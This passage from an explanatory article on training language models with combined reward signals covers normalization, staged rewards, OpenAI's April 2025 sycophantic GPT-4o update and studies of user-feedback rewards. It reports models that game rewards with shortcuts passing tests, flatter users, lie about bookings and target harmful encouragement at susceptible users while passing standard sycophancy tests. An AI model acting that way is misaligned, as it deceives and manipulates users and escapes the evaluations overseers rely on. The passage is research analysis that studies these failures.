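If the target review score is 0.7 and the average is 0.6, the weight on reviews rises, however well the programs do on their tests. Once the average passes 0.7, the weight falls. Other rewards therefore can't overwhelm the feedback for long, and the policy also has less incentive to keep raising approval.

Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the turning points depend on how the reward models are correlated. So a safe limit that developers measured for human feedback alone may be wrong once they add a test reward. To find the new limit, they need a measure of quality that they trust more than either score.

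Later work uses ranges more simply. Ye and colleagues give the reward for good writing only if a caption is between half and twice as long as the reference caption. Both limits mattered. With an upper limit of three times the reference and no lower limit, captions shrank to an average length of 80 and the DCScore was 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the chosen range. With a lower limit of one half and an upper limit of three times, the average length rose to 313. The DCScore rose slightly to 54.0, but the CapArena score dropped from −19.0 to −62.7, so the right range depends on which measure the developers trust.

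### Adding preference rewards late

Developers can also use the signals at different times. When training R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards and general instruction prompts only in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage.

The stated reason for the schedule was reward hacking, not dilution, so it mainly protected skills learned from outcome rewards against a flawed model of preferences. The schedule isn't evidence that late feedback is more informative, and a developer with more reliable feedback might not need to keep the final phase so short.

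Staging avoids the problems of a sum while only one signal is active, because no other signal can offset or outweigh it. When human feedback comes late, reviewers also judge outputs close to those of the finished model. But later training can undo earlier learning, as it did with Xi and colleagues' critic when the second stage no longer rewarded correct verdicts. DeepSeek kept its rule-based rewards on reasoning prompts during the last 400 steps, so its final phase still combined signals.

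### Keeping feedback influential when it is wrong

All of this assumes that the feedback deserves its influence. For the earlier table in which the unnoticed shortcut passes the tests, the two methods give these advantages:

| Output | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Visible shortcut | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | +1.4 | +1.4 |

Normalizing the rewards separately leaves the unnoticed shortcut just as far ahead and discourages honest work slightly more. Counting reviews only for programs that pass their tests would also favour the shortcut, because it passes. Capping the review score could help if approval stops tracking quality above some level, but it wouldn't help here because honest work and the unnoticed shortcut get the same review score.

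Joarder and colleagues found the same limit in their training runs. Trained on agreement alone, the model learned to produce long outputs that ended in the same answer, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.8% to 0% within 20 steps. Trained on self-certainty alone, it learned to repeat a short, confident template that never reached an answer. Trained on both rewards, normalized separately, it took longer to collapse, but its score still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. It stayed stable only when training also penalized changes to the 2% of words that contributed most to the collapse.

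None of these experiments on normalization used people's judgements as rewards. Liu and colleagues used automatic checks, Ye and colleagues used language-model judges, and the rewards in the GSM8K runs came from the model itself. The arithmetic is the same for human scores, but reviewers' scores are noisier than a length check, and GDPO magnifies the noise as well as the useful signal. If reviewers are often fooled, raising their share of the update from 4% to 50% also rewards the policy more for fooling them.

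## When the added reward term is user feedback: ChatGPT in April 2025

In the best-documented production case, the added reward was itself a form of human feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

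### What the update changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, among others.

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

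This can happen even if every change passes its own test. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. One change gives the flattering answer an extra 0.15 and another gives it an extra 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering one scores 0.05 higher.

### Testers' remarks and A/B tests

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, though none of those it used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. These results were favourable too.

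Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but the remarks were a sign of a problem that the numbers didn't show. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these remarks alone. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

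The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model on. Those ratings could have risen because the answers were better or just because they were more agreeable. The testers' impressions were less subject to this problem.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

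OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes all concern how OpenAI reviews and announces models, and it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

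### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. It didn't publish an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time to measure its effect, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't say what its primary reward signal was, or whether that signal came from human judgements.

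The closest published experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, the rewards for helpfulness and safety were learned from annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

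In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Too much training on hearts could also make it end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell at both weights, though Han and colleagues describe the gains in hearts as compatible with both. The higher weight lowered helpfulness further but lowered safety by about the same amount.

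Meta's result supports OpenAI's explanation because a modest reward for users' reactions changed the model's tone and made it do worse on the other goals. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so the reward for hearts could have this effect without outweighing the reward for helpfulness on the same answer. However, reward models' scores for helpfulness and safety don't directly measure sycophancy, and Meta's result can't show what happened in OpenAI's training.

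### Why users' ratings differ from annotators' judgements

Unlike trained annotators, who usually follow guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions, users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own work or beliefs, and only when they feel like it. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages got a heart. Users often gave one as a warm way to end a conversation, and they tended not to react positively when the model refused a request, even if refusing was right.

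Williams and colleagues give several other reasons why users' ratings can be misleading. Users may prefer answers that confirm their views, rate advice before its consequences appear, or not see what a chatbot did on their behalf. Some deliberately reward harmful behaviour. Annotators share some of these weaknesses, as the studies of human judges showed. But a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it can adapt its tricks to the individual, because a user's messages reveal a lot about that user.

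Annotators don't reliably prevent sycophancy either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that 11 models protected users' self-image far more than people did, and that preference datasets rewarded this behaviour.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how real users respond to sycophancy, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no such instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed for a different answer in a test of truthfulness, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

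Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their e-mails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions. If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, training on them would discourage candour, but might not make an already agreeable model much more sycophantic. Each study had only about 50 people per version, though, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small preference for flattery.

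### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested four settings, including the ticket-booking chatbot described earlier. In the other three, users talked about personal problems, asked whether to do something harmful, or asked political questions. Language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in repeated rounds on these ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, leaving out the risks of bad decisions and agreeing with extreme political views.

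At first, all the users rewarded such answers. The researchers then made most users in the personal-problems setting prefer good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. The other users' ratings didn't prevent it because the model could treat the two groups differently.

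An average rating can hide this almost completely. If approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 30% to 90% and everyone else's stays the same, overall approval rises by 1.2 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into each round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The model did look safer on benchmarks, however.
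- **Filtering.** They had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. So the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised to add might not detect a model that flatters only certain users.

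These experiments differ from OpenAI's case in that they used simulated users and trained mainly on ratings, whereas OpenAI added ratings to several other training signals.

### Learning from users' written replies

Users often explain in their next message what was wrong with a response, which a thumbs-down can't convey. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. About 27% of user messages repeated or refined a request and included some feedback, while only about 1% expressed praise.

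The researchers had a small Llama model revise its answers based on users' feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions. A language model, asked which answer the user would rate higher, chose the trained model's answers over ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. But when the model revised its answers without seeing the feedback, the figure was still 46.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had written.

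The method also needed reward models, which Jin and colleagues used to discard poor training examples, including revisions that scored lower than the original answers. The model improved by 23.4 points on the user-based evaluation with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. This fits the supporting view, because a second reward signal made noisy human comments more useful.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, training on rewrites based on the complaints raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on longer, harder ones from 28.0 to 23.4. The drop may have occurred because learning to guess what users left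 unsaid makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

A third method uses the reply to find the words that caused the problem. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare how likely each word of the original answer is before and after the model reads the user's reply:

advantage of a word = log [P(word | conversation and reply) / P(word | conversation)]

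If a user complains that an answer is too informal, the probability of "Hey" might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Its advantage is then about −1.6, while the advantages of words that the complaint doesn't affect stay near zero. GRPO normally gives every word the same advantage. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 49.3% to 51.9%.

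The same formula could also teach a model to give in to users who are wrong. If a user wrongly disputes a correct answer and the objection leads the model to assign a lower probability to the words of that answer, training discourages those words. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

The main evaluations in these three papers cover instruction following, reasoning, general quality and fit with users' preferences, but none measures sycophancy. A more agreeable model might even score higher on preference fit. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) warns that adapting to a user's feedback may create a loop in which a model increasingly reinforces that user's existing views, including false ones.

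### Adding a weaker signal to a stronger one

Developers still have reason to use users' ratings after the April failure. OpenAI says its thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi's study supports this, although it looked at written reactions rather than thumbs ratings. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they sampled and were no more common among the answers that drew complaints. So most complaints were about poor answers rather than justified refusals.

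Praise was less trustworthy, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised the model for getting around its safety rules. A developer might therefore trust a thumbs-down more than a thumbs-up.

Ratings are also rare, so each answer provides little information on average. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and users give a heart to 0.15% of the good ones and 0.05% of the bad ones. A heart then raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to 75%. But nearly all answers get no heart, so the average is about 0.0002 bits per answer. That is a thousandth of what a judge's verdict provided in the opening section's example.

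A company with millions of users can make up for some of this by collecting many ratings, because random errors average out. But a preference for agreement that users share does not average out, so training a reward model on more ratings will only make it predict that preference more accurately.

Even without such a bias, the weights matter. Suppose experts' and users' scores have unrelated errors, typically 0.1 for experts and 0.5 for users. A simple average of the two has an error of about 0.25, much worse than the experts' scores alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the experts' scores get 25 times as much weight, and the error falls only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.098. Adding the weaker signal to each score therefore helps little at best, and giving it too much weight can make the score much less accurate.

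Developers can also use ratings outside the reward. For its social chatbots, Meta made trained annotators' preferences the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that they tested several user signals and kept only two, predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select training examples, and describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. Their goal was to increase engagement, so the chatbots' success doesn't show that this arrangement prevents sycophancy.
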